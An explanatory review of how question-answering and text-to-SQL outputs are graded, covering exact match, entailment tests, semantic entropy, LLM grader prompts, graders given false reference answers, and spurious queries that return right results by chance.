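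To see how people apply the definition, the researchers collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, each with a question, a passage, a reference answer and a candidate answer that had failed exact match. Raters first said whether the candidate was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it would give the person asking at least the same information. If it wouldn't, they said whether it left out something important or added something misleading. Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Two randomly chosen raters of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

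Exact match rejects many good answers, enough to distort scores. For BiDAF, an older question-answering system, exact match gave an accuracy of 71.6%, while human judgement gave 83.3%. For Luke, a much better system, the figures were 89.8% and 96.8%.

Bulian and colleagues also trained a small classifier, BEM, on the ratings. On test examples it agreed with people 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for token F1 with the best cut-off and 54.7% for exact match. A symmetrised version agreed only 84.6% of the time, which suggests that raters treated the two directions differently. BEM was trained only on phrases copied from passages, and in a small experiment it generally accepted answers that added specific details. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2022, because a modern language model may have made those details up. For example, BEM might accept "Warsaw, in 1876" even though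 the year is wrong.

### Testing what follows from each answer

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, make the direction of the comparison explicit. Their method has three steps:

1. Combine the question with each answer to make a statement. "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Warsaw" become "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw".
2. Ask a language model whether the candidate's statement entails the reference's statement, and then whether the reference's entails the candidate's.
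3. Read off the relation from the two replies.

The Curie candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Entails the reference? | Follows from the reference? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warszawa" | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| "16 Freta Street, Warsaw" | Yes | No | More specific |
| "Warsaw, in 1867" | Yes | No | More specific |
| "Poland" | No | Yes | More general |
| "A city on the Vistula" | No | Yes | More general |
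| "She was born in 1867" | No | No | Unrelated |
| "Kraków" | No | No | Unrelated |

The test relies on background knowledge, since a model can infer "Poland" from "Warsaw" only if it has learned that Warsaw is in Poland. The test also groups a true reply about Curie's birth year with a false reply about her birthplace. This is the right result for grading content, because neither reply gives the correct answer.

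Yao and Barbosa applied the method to answers from five systems to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The numbers in each group were:

| Relation to the reference | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | 514 | 168 |
| Equivalent | 10,061 | 7,890 |
| More general | 1,000 | 460 |
| Unrelated | 3,470 | 1,172 |

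Yao and Barbosa accepted answers in the first three groups and compared the results with human verdicts. On Natural Questions, the method agreed with people on 88% to 93% of answers, depending on the system that wrote them, while two people agreed with each other on 95% to 97%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ran the entailment tests. It had done worse in the study that supplied the human verdicts, which simply asked it whether an answer was right. On answers from Microsoft's BingChat, it agreed with people 69.5% of the time when asked directly, 80.4% with the best of several prompts, and 88.1% when it tested entailment. Splitting the decision into smaller ones therefore helped GPT-3.5 considerably, but it is several generations old and a current model may need less help.

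Yao and Barbosa passed answers that were more general than the reference because the people who had marked the answers were told to accept any level of detail. For example, when the question was where the body best absorbs iron and the reference was "in the duodenum", the human marker accepted "the small intestine". Failing the more general answers instead changed agreement with the human markers by at most about two percentage points. The effect was small because these answers made up only 7% of the Natural Questions sample. It would be larger in a test where models often give vague answers.

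People were less likely to accept a more general answer than an equivalent one, and much less likely to accept an unrelated one. They accepted more specific answers slightly more often than equivalent ones on Natural Questions but less often on TriviaQA. False details may partly explain this, since "Warsaw, in 1876" entails "Warsaw" just as "Warsaw, in 1867" does.

Yao and Barbosa also tried giving partial marks to more general answers. A model lists the steps that lead from the reference to the candidate and flags any outside information or assumptions it needed. One version of the score deducts 10 points per step, 3 per piece of outside information and 5 per assumption. To get from "Warsaw" to "Poland", a model might write that Curie was born in Warsaw, that Warsaw is in Poland, and that Curie was therefore born in Poland. These three steps and one outside fact give a score of −33. Scores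 of this kind predicted human verdicts with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer that people accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen one they rejected, so guessing would give 0.5.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, return to entailment for a different reason: newer models put short answers inside long responses. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one model named each man's nationality and profession before concluding that both were "of the same nationality". The reference answer was "yes". Balamurali and Cheng test only whether the candidate entails the reference, using a small model trained for that task. They combine its score with a flag for whether the reference string appears anywhere in the candidate.

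Balamurali and Cheng tested the method on 3,000 answers from five language models, with three people marking each answer. It agreed with the majority verdict on 84.5% of answers. (The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, which its results table does not support.) GPT-4o, a far larger model, and the entailment test without the flag each agreed on 83.6%. Token F1 agreed on only 28.5%, because a long answer shares few of its words with a short reference even when it is right. The comparison with GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o had to reply with a bare 1 or 0 and had no room to reason. Still, the method costs less and did as well as GPT-4o used in this simple way.

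When the grader tests only whether the answer entails the reference, "Poland" now fails because it doesn't entail "Warsaw", but an answer that contains the reference and any amount of extra material still passes. The flag brings back an old problem, because "Kraków, not Warsaw" contains the string "Warsaw".

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Two-way entailment can also compare a model's answers with one another, without any reference. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted to measure how unsure a model is. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is unsure only about wording, so its answers should count as one. They therefore sample several answers to the same question and put two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The probability of a group, p(c), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and the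 *semantic entropy* is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. As three separate answers these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt the model has.

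The grouping step is itself a content grader, and Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 pairs of answers they had labelled by hand. It was right for 92.7% of the pairs from TriviaQA and 95.5% of those from CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. To save time, the program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. This works if sameness of meaning is transitive, as it should be, but the judgments of a classifier that makes mistakes may not be.

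In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which answers were wrong. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over the ungrouped answers. It can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer, such as "Kraków", has a semantic entropy of zero.

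The grouping step can also be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes said "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as unsure. By the same rule, "Warsaw" and "16 Freta Street, Warsaw" belong to different groups. Two-way entailment compares everything the answers say, including details nobody asked for. Groenendijk and Stokhof's test compares only the answers that two statements give to the question, so it would group the two Warsaw answers together. It would also group the two dates together if the question was about the year, but separate them if it was about the day.

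Some researchers have dropped entailment for this reason. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues that adding a little correct detail or reordering the information is enough to make two-way entailment fail. Instead, it measures the similarity of the answers' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still groups answers, but by the distance between their embeddings. It isn't clear that this produces better groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by several methods with a human rater's, and entailment and embeddings came about equally close. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two answers is more specific.

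### What grader prompts ask for

Many benchmarks now use a large language model as the grader. The model receives the reference answer, the candidate answer, written instructions and usually the question, and returns a verdict. The prompt determines which answers count as the same, and the prompts used in 2026 differ a good deal.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) test models on questions about large collections of documents in *CorpusQA*. They prompt the grader to judge whether two answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem". The grader couldn't solve it anyway, because it is given the question but not the documents. The instruction matters more when a grader could attempt the problem and might then use its own answer instead of the reference, though graders may not follow it.

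*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) prompts its grader to judge whether the model's answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer", which combines a question about truth with one about content. The two questions have the same answer as long as the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, no answer can be both correct and equivalent to it, so a grader that followed the prompt strictly would reject every answer.

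The prompts also differ on extra detail. The *CorpusQA* prompt doesn't mention it, so the grader has to decide whether to accept "Warsaw, in 1867". *StudyBench* (2026), which tests physics problems, tells the grader to accept a correct answer inside a longer explanation if the concept it names is unambiguously the right one. "Warsaw, in 1867" would pass under that rule, and so might "Warsaw, in 1876", because the rule concerns only the named concept. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) tells the grader to fail any response that contains several conflicting final answers, so a model can't get credit for "Warsaw or Kraków" when only one is right.

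Papers differ in how they grade partial answers. *Routes of Reasoning* fails incomplete answers. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) tells the grader to be conservative and to reject any answer that is vaguer or more generic than the reference, as well as any answer the grader is unsure about. "Poland" would therefore fail as an answer to where Marie Curie was born, because it leaves out the city. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) asks whether the "core meaning" of the two answers is consistent, so a grader could reasonably pass or fail "Poland", depending on whether it counts the city as part of the core. *PhysElite* (2026) allows a verdict of "partially correct" when the model gets only some parts of a multi-part problem right. That verdict would suit "in 1867" as a reply to "When and where was Marie Curie born?", but not "Poland", which answers one part vaguely.

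Graders also differ on when two numerical answers match. *Routes of Reasoning* requires the same mathematical object, so it rejects 0.707 when the reference is √2/2. *StudyBench* accepts anything within about 2% of the reference if the problem asks for an estimate. Both rules are sensible for their own problems, but a model's score depends partly on which rule the grader followed, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how much.

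Some evaluations use a language model only to recheck answers that a simpler method rejects. For questions that require a web search, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* runs exact match first and sends only the failures to a model, which saves money. Compared with exact match alone, this reduces false rejections, but it can't correct false acceptances and may add more.

Test writers can also make the decision easier by choosing questions with simple answers. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) required each answer in its olympiad section to be a single number or formula, or in biology a short phrase that a grader can match loosely. Such questions are easier to write in physics and chemistry than in biology, so the need for answers that are easy to grade led the section to include more of those two subjects.

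### Eight classes of answer

Most of these methods end in a pass or a fail, which hides the difference between a vague answer and a false one. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers into eight classes instead. The table lists them from best to worst, with examples for the Curie question where it has one:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
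| Exact | Identical to the reference | "Warsaw" |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | "Warszawa" |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | Three other cities, if the question is "Name three cities in Europe" |
| Overinclusive-valid | The right answer plus true additions | "Warsaw, in 1867" |
| Partial | Only some of the required information | "Poland" |
| Overinclusive-invalid | The right answer plus false additions | "Warsaw, in 1876" |
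| Invalid | A wrong answer | "Kraków" |
| Contradictory | Explicitly denies the reference or the question's premise | "She was not born in Warsaw" |

The first three classes rank equally. Yotkova and colleagues present the order as a design choice and say that users may swap neighbouring classes. For instance, someone who cares mainly about the city might prefer "Warsaw, in 1876" to "Poland".

"She was born in 1867" goes in the invalid class, which holds every answer that fits nowhere else. It isn't partial because it contains none of the required information, and it isn't an alternative correct answer because it doesn't answer the question. The invalid class gives it a suitably low rank, but a count of invalid answers doesn't distinguish false answers from true statements about something else.

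The accompanying benchmark has 8,827 examples, based on multiple-choice questions from school and university tests with the options removed. A language model wrote a candidate answer for each question to fit a given class, such as one that keeps the reference answer and adds one false detail. People then relabelled 1,638 of the examples, and their labels agreed well with the intended ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.88 when larger disagreements counted for more, so most disagreements were between nearby classes. Only one person labelled each example, so the study doesn't show how often people would disagree with each other.

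Yotkova and colleagues also propose a score, CAP, that extends the entailment method. A classifier estimates the probabilities that statement A entails statement B, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Then

D(A → B) = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

They chose the weights that best reproduced the order of the classes on 1,000 examples. On the remaining 7,827, CAP put 77.7% of pairs from different ranks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best older measure, a translation metric called COMET, got 61.1%, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings, got 56.2%. The comparison left out prompted language models, so it doesn't show whether CAP would beat the graders that most new benchmarks use.

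Because of a flaw in its formula, CAP can score a vague answer above a fuller one even when the classifier is certain and always right. "Poland" follows from "Warsaw" but does not entail it, so "Poland" scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. "Warsaw, in 1867" entails "Warsaw" but does not follow from it, so "Warsaw, in 1867" scores 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. The vague answer gets more than twice the score of the fuller one, although the table ranks it lower. On the benchmark, partial answers averaged 0.84 and right answers with true additions averaged 0.50. CAP put only 16% of such pairs in the intended order.

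CAP also has trouble with right answers that differ from the reference, which are common in practice. Yotkova and colleagues had people classify answers that three models gave to a sample of the questions. Of 999 answers from GPT-4o, 111 matched the reference exactly, 268 were equivalent to it, 235 were alternative correct answers, and 213 were right with true additions. CAP gave the alternative correct answers an average of 0.32, not far above the 0.26 it gave to invalid ones, because a different right answer usually neither entails the reference nor follows from it. These answers are probably more common here because the questions were originally multiple-choice, so each needed only one right option on its list. Without the list, a question may have many right answers that the key doesn't include.

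## Do language model graders follow the reference answer or their own beliefs?

A grader that compares a candidate answer with a reference should base its verdict on those two texts and the question. But a language model has often learned the answer to the question too, and when the reference is true, we can't tell from the model's verdicts whether it used the reference or its memory. A grader that ignored the reference "Warsaw" and relied on its memory would still pass "Warsaw" and fail "Kraków".

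Agreement between graders doesn't show whether they follow the reference answer or their own beliefs. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. The researchers read through the disagreements and found that Gemini occasionally drew on outside knowledge. It may also have done so in other cases without changing the verdict. Giving a grader a false reference answer would show which it follows.

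### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen graders this way: three from OpenAI, three of Meta's Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. For each question they replaced the true reference with a false one, and they had a model write one candidate answer to match each reference. This gives four pairings, shown here for the Curie question:

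| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | "Curie was born in Warsaw" | Pass |
| "Warsaw" | "Curie was born in Kraków" | Fail |
| "Kraków" | "Curie was born in Kraków" | Pass |
| "Kraków" | "Curie was born in Warsaw" | Fail |

The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference. Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, and the paper's main measure is

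accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

The gap is zero for a grader that always follows the reference and 100 percentage points for one that checks only truth, because that grader is always right with the original references and always wrong with the swapped ones.

A *random swap* replaced the correct reference with the answer to another question in the same dataset, where both answers were of the same type, such as a person or a number. Some of the resulting references were absurd. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, a random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which for this question was the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

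With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps on SciQ lowered accuracy less, to 77.1% for GPT-4o and 78.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Rejecting a match and accepting a truth

A grader given a false reference can wrongly reject a candidate that matches it or wrongly accept a true candidate that doesn't. The table gives the rate of each error for nine of the graders, again for random swaps on SciQ. The "reasoning" versions of Qwen are trained to write out their working before they answer.

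| Grader | Accuracy gap (points) | Rejects a candidate that matches the false reference | Accepts a true candidate that does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 44.3 | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 40.0 | 7.3% | 76.0% |
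| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 13.8 | 5.6% | 25.4% |

Rejecting an answer that matched the reference was the more common error for nine of the thirteen graders. Lee and colleagues emphasise this error, but it doesn't show that a grader checks only truth. GPT-4o rejected most candidates that matched the reference and most that didn't, as if an answer had to be true *and* match the reference.

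Accepting a true candidate that doesn't match the false reference is better evidence of grading by truth. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B did this 76.0% of the time. When the reference was true, it accepted only 3.3% of the false candidates, so it wasn't just lenient. It also accepted most candidates that matched the false reference, so it seems to have passed any answer that was either true or a match. Its accuracy gap is close to that of the ordinary Qwen-3-4B, which seems to have required both, so the gap alone can't distinguish graders that make opposite errors.

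GPT-5 came closest to following the reference. It accepted 8.2% of true candidates that didn't match the reference, but this figure probably overstates how often it graded by truth, since it also accepted 4.8% of false candidates that didn't match a true reference.

Every candidate answer in this experiment addresses its question, so the experiment doesn't test whether graders reject irrelevant truths such as "She was born in 1867". A grader could do well here and still mark such an answer correct.

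### Do the graders' beliefs cause the errors?

Lee and colleagues think that graders fail because they rely on what they learned in training more than on the reference. To test this, they had each grader answer the questions without a reference. Where its answer differed from the dataset's, they used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. For example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism", so "secularism" became the new reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap nearly vanished, so swapping a reference does little harm if the new one matches the grader's own answer.

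The control supports the paper's explanation, but less strongly than it first appears. In these questions, the *original* reference contradicts the grader's belief. If such a conflict were enough to cause errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original references, making the gap clearly negative rather than close to zero. The graders may have held these beliefs weakly, since these were questions on which they disagreed with the dataset. Or they may tolerate a reference they disagree with as long as it is believable, which would also explain why plausible swaps reduced accuracy less.

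Other results suggest that the strength of the model's belief matters. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict under the standard prompt but the wrong one when told to reason first. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference in its written reasoning. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o rejected the candidate answer on the grounds that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

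Telling the grader to follow the reference helps only somewhat. The standard prompt came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, and had no instructions for references that looked wrong. Adding an instruction to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge cut GPT-4o's gap on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first raised the gap to 66.2, but with plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets.

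### Newer graders mostly follow the reference

Greater capability does seem to help, at least in models trained to reason, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it does not solve the problem. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen-3, the gap fell from 40.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 13.8 at 30 billion. The paper's figures do support its conclusion when it comes to size in models that don't reason before answering. On SciQ's random swaps, the gap grew from 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to 57.6 for the 72-billion one.

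A test of later models also found that they largely follow the reference. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Each model marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a solution that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for instance by flipping a sign or multiplying a value by ten. The table shows how far each model's marks were from those of human markers, as a share of the marks available:

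| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

All five models graded less accurately with a false solution than with none. In many of the largest errors, a model gave a correct answer almost no marks because the answer differed from the false solution. The models often marked these same answers correctly when they had no solution to defer to.

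The models did not defer completely to the false solution. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, their average error with a false solution ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60, whereas a grader that failed every answer that differed from the solution would have come closer to 1. This is partly because the instructions, which told the models to compare answers strictly with the solution, also let them give credit for a different method if it was clearly correct. The models also had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not hold for a grader that reasons first.

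Lee and colleagues count a grade as correct when the grader rejects a true answer because the reference is false, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error because the student was right. Both choices are reasonable, since the first study measures whether the grader follows instructions and the second measures whether the student gets a fair mark.

### Correct answers that the reference omits

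Graders that follow the reference also fail correct answers that it omits. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a grader that saw only the reference answers with people who judged whether each answer was factually correct. Of 624 answers, the grader wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the list of reference answers was incomplete.

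For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the only reference answer was "Cleveland", which used to be correct. The grader therefore marked "Columbus", now the correct answer, as wrong. That verdict was right as a comparison of content, because the two answers name different cities. The model lost the mark because the reference was out of date.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance on legal questions when a grader and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The grader failed 10.8% of all answers even though the raters accepted them, and passed 0.9% that the raters rejected. It therefore failed about 15% of the answers that the raters accepted. Some of these agreed with the official answer but left out detail, as "Poland" would if the official answer were "Warsaw". Whether failing them is a mistake depends on how much detail the test requires.

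Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that follows the references when an answer matches them and looks for other evidence when it doesn't. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone. It then turns the passages it finds into a short note on the facts, or reports that they don't settle the question. It never sees the candidate, so it can't search for evidence that favours it.
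2. The grader decides whether the candidate commits to one answer. A candidate that says nothing about what was asked gets 0, and one that offers several answers without choosing gets 0.25.
3. The grader compares a single answer with the references. An answer that is equivalent, or more specific and consistent, gets 1.
4. If the answer doesn't match, the grader turns to the note. The answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
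5. If the note is silent, a vaguer answer gets 0.85 and one that gives only some of the requested items gets 0.6. For an answer that differs from the references altogether, the grader falls back on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.
6. If the answer says something false about the very thing asked, its score is multiplied by 0.25.

A program calculates this score, B, from the grader's choices. The grader also estimates the probability, h, that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is 0.9B + 0.1h.

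"Columbus" gets full marks because the note supports it, even though it differs from the references. "She was born in 1867" should get 0 or close to it in step 2. Step 2 is needed because a note about Curie might well give her birth year, and a grader that checked only whether the facts supported the statement would then pass it.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers, of which people labelled 400. The table compares it with the best of eight other graders, a language model that saw only the references and gave each answer 1 or 0:

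| | References only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit given to wrong answers | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Average credit withheld from correct answers | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Average of the two errors | 0.112 | 0.077 |

FactForm withheld less than half as much credit from correct answers, but gave more than twice as much to wrong ones. One question was which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, and the reference answer was 8. FactForm passed the wrong answer "9" because of a loosely worded note that a gale spans forces 8 and 9.

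Retrieved facts account for only part of the gain. Without the note, FactForm's average error was still 0.087, so most of the improvement came from the form and the grader's own knowledge. The advantage also depended on the grading model. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the reference-only graders on the answers they all scored. Matching the references is also hard to improve on when they are complete and current. On answers that the original dataset had marked correct, the reference-only grader had an error of 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm.

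### Why the direction of errors matters

The 71 errors lower scores overall because 66 are wrongful failures and only 5 are wrongful passes. If a grader wrongly fails five answers in a hundred and wrongly passes another five, the model's overall score doesn't change, but if it wrongly fails ten, the score drops by ten points. Wrongful failures can also change how models rank unless every model loses the same number of points, and a model that knows Columbus has overtaken Cleveland loses more than one that doesn't.

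Feng and colleagues worked out the effect for a different decision, which is how to estimate a model's confidence in its answers. A developer might use the probability the model states, or adjust it with a formula fitted to past results. Developers usually choose between the two by comparing Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

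Suppose a correct answer has a stated confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. With the right label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.0784, so the stated confidence is better. If the grader wrongly fails the answer, they become 1 and 0.5184, and the adjusted confidence looks better. In general, if method *a* gives answer *i* the probability pₐᵢ and method *b* gives it p_bᵢ, the grader's errors change the difference between their Brier scores by

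−2 × average of (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

where sᵢ is the grader's score and Yᵢ is the true label. An error has no effect if the two methods give the same confidence. Wrongly failing a correct answer always favours the method that was less confident in it, so if most of these errors fall on answers where the same method is less confident, they add up.

In a pilot study with 141 answers, exact match failed 48 of the 115 correct answers and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. The methods chosen with exact match beat the model's stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored with human labels. A system that withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100, and only 7.8 more wrong ones, if it used these methods instead of the stated confidence. The reversal between exact-match and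 human labels was much weaker on new questions, at 0.017 points, which is too small to rule out chance. The formula holds for any set of answers, but it is unclear how often grading errors are large enough to lead to a bad choice of method.

### Asking for truth or for consistency

A grader's instructions can also push it towards truth or towards the reference. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models use a five-point scale to rate a known correct and a known wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions. Each model did this with two prompts. With one, it rated how truthful and non-misleading the answer was, without seeing a reference. With the other, it was given a correct reference and rated how consistent the answer was with it.

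| | Truthfulness, no reference | Consistency with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Difference between the averages | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The second prompt separated right from wrong answers much better, but this comparison overstates its advantage. The correct answers came from the same answer key as the references, so the grader was in effect comparing a text with itself. The prompts also differed in what they asked and in whether they included a reference, so the study can't show how much the wording mattered. The lower ratings for wrong answers are more informative, since those answers did not copy the reference.

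Neither prompt tells the grader to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. "She was born in 1867" is true, so a grader could give it 5 for truthfulness. It also doesn't contradict the reference, "Warsaw", so a grader could count it as consistent and give it 5 on the other scale too. The SimpleQA prompt avoids this problem by telling the grader to pass an answer only if it contains the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. "She was born in 1867" neither contains nor contradicts that information, so it would be graded "not attempted".

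### When to defer to the reference

A grader should defer to the reference answer when a question has one acceptable answer and someone has checked that the reference gives it. This matters most for questions the grader can't answer itself. According to *No Free Labels* (2025), graders without a correct reference agree well with experts only on questions they can answer, and references written by experts largely fix this. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader's accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 without the reference or any background information. Part of that advantage comes simply from correct answers repeating the reference.

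A grader should also follow the reference answer when a test deliberately departs from common knowledge. If a test gives a model a document that says the capital of France is Lyon and asks what capital the document names, the grader should mark "Paris" wrong, even if it would otherwise judge that answer correct.

A grader should not fail an answer merely for differing from the reference when the reference is out of date or is only one of several good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a reference alone did not help a grader find errors in summaries, which can be accurate in many ways. The reference may have led the grader to flag more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring rules.

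When an answer doesn't match such a reference, the grader should check whether the answer addresses the question and whether independent evidence supports it. The grader's memory is a poor substitute because it may be out of date in the same way as the reference. If the answer is right, the test's maintainers should correct the reference, which for the Ohio question means replacing "Cleveland" with "Columbus". Until then, FactForm could still pass "Cleveland", because it awards full marks for a match without consulting its note.

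## Why can two database queries return the same result and still ask different things?

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and *text-to-SQL* is the task of translating ordinary questions into SQL. A model receives a question and a description of the database's tables, and writes a query. The usual grader runs this query and a human-written reference query on the same test database, and passes the model's query if the two results match. The share of the model's queries that pass is its *execution accuracy*.

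Execution accuracy copes well with rewording, because two queries can look quite different and still return the same rows. But two queries that ask different things can also return the same rows by chance. Suppose the test database has one table, called `scientists`:

| name | birthplace | birth_year |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Warsaw | 1867 |
| Max Planck | Kiel | 1858 |
| Lise Meitner | Vienna | 1878 |

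The question is "Which scientists were born in Warsaw?" The reference query is

`SELECT name FROM scientists WHERE birthplace = 'Warsaw'`

and the candidate is

`SELECT name FROM scientists WHERE birth_year = 1867`

Suppose the reference query selects people born in Warsaw and the candidate query selects people born in 1867. Both return "Marie Curie", so the candidate passes if we compare only the results. If we add Benoit Mandelbrot, who was born in Warsaw in 1924, to the database, the reference returns two names and the candidate still returns one.

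A database is like one possible situation, so matching results show only that the queries agree in that situation. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, define a stricter standard. Two queries q₁ and q₂ are *semantically equivalent* if

q₁(w) = q₂(w) for every possible database w

*Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) explains that no general procedure can decide whether any two queries meet this standard, but that one database on which their results differ shows that they don't. Stricter graders therefore look for such a database.

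### Right results by the wrong route

The problem is older than today's language models. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied programs that answer questions about tables from the web. One table lists race results:

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
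| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

The answer to the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is Thailand. A correct program finds the first-place rows and returns the venue of the last one. Another program takes the first-place row with the longest time, and a third subtracts one from the year in the bottom row and looks up the venue for the resulting year, 2007. Both also return Thailand. Pasupat and Liang called such programs *spurious* because they reach the right result without expressing what the question means.

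Spurious programs were a practical problem because researchers often trained systems on questions and answers alone, with no reference program. Pasupat and Liang found that about 25,000 programs on average gave the right answer to each question. To filter out the spurious ones, they altered each table by redrawing the cells in its columns, then paid people to answer the question again for a few of the altered tables. On one altered table, the correct program returns China, while the longest-time program returns Germany.

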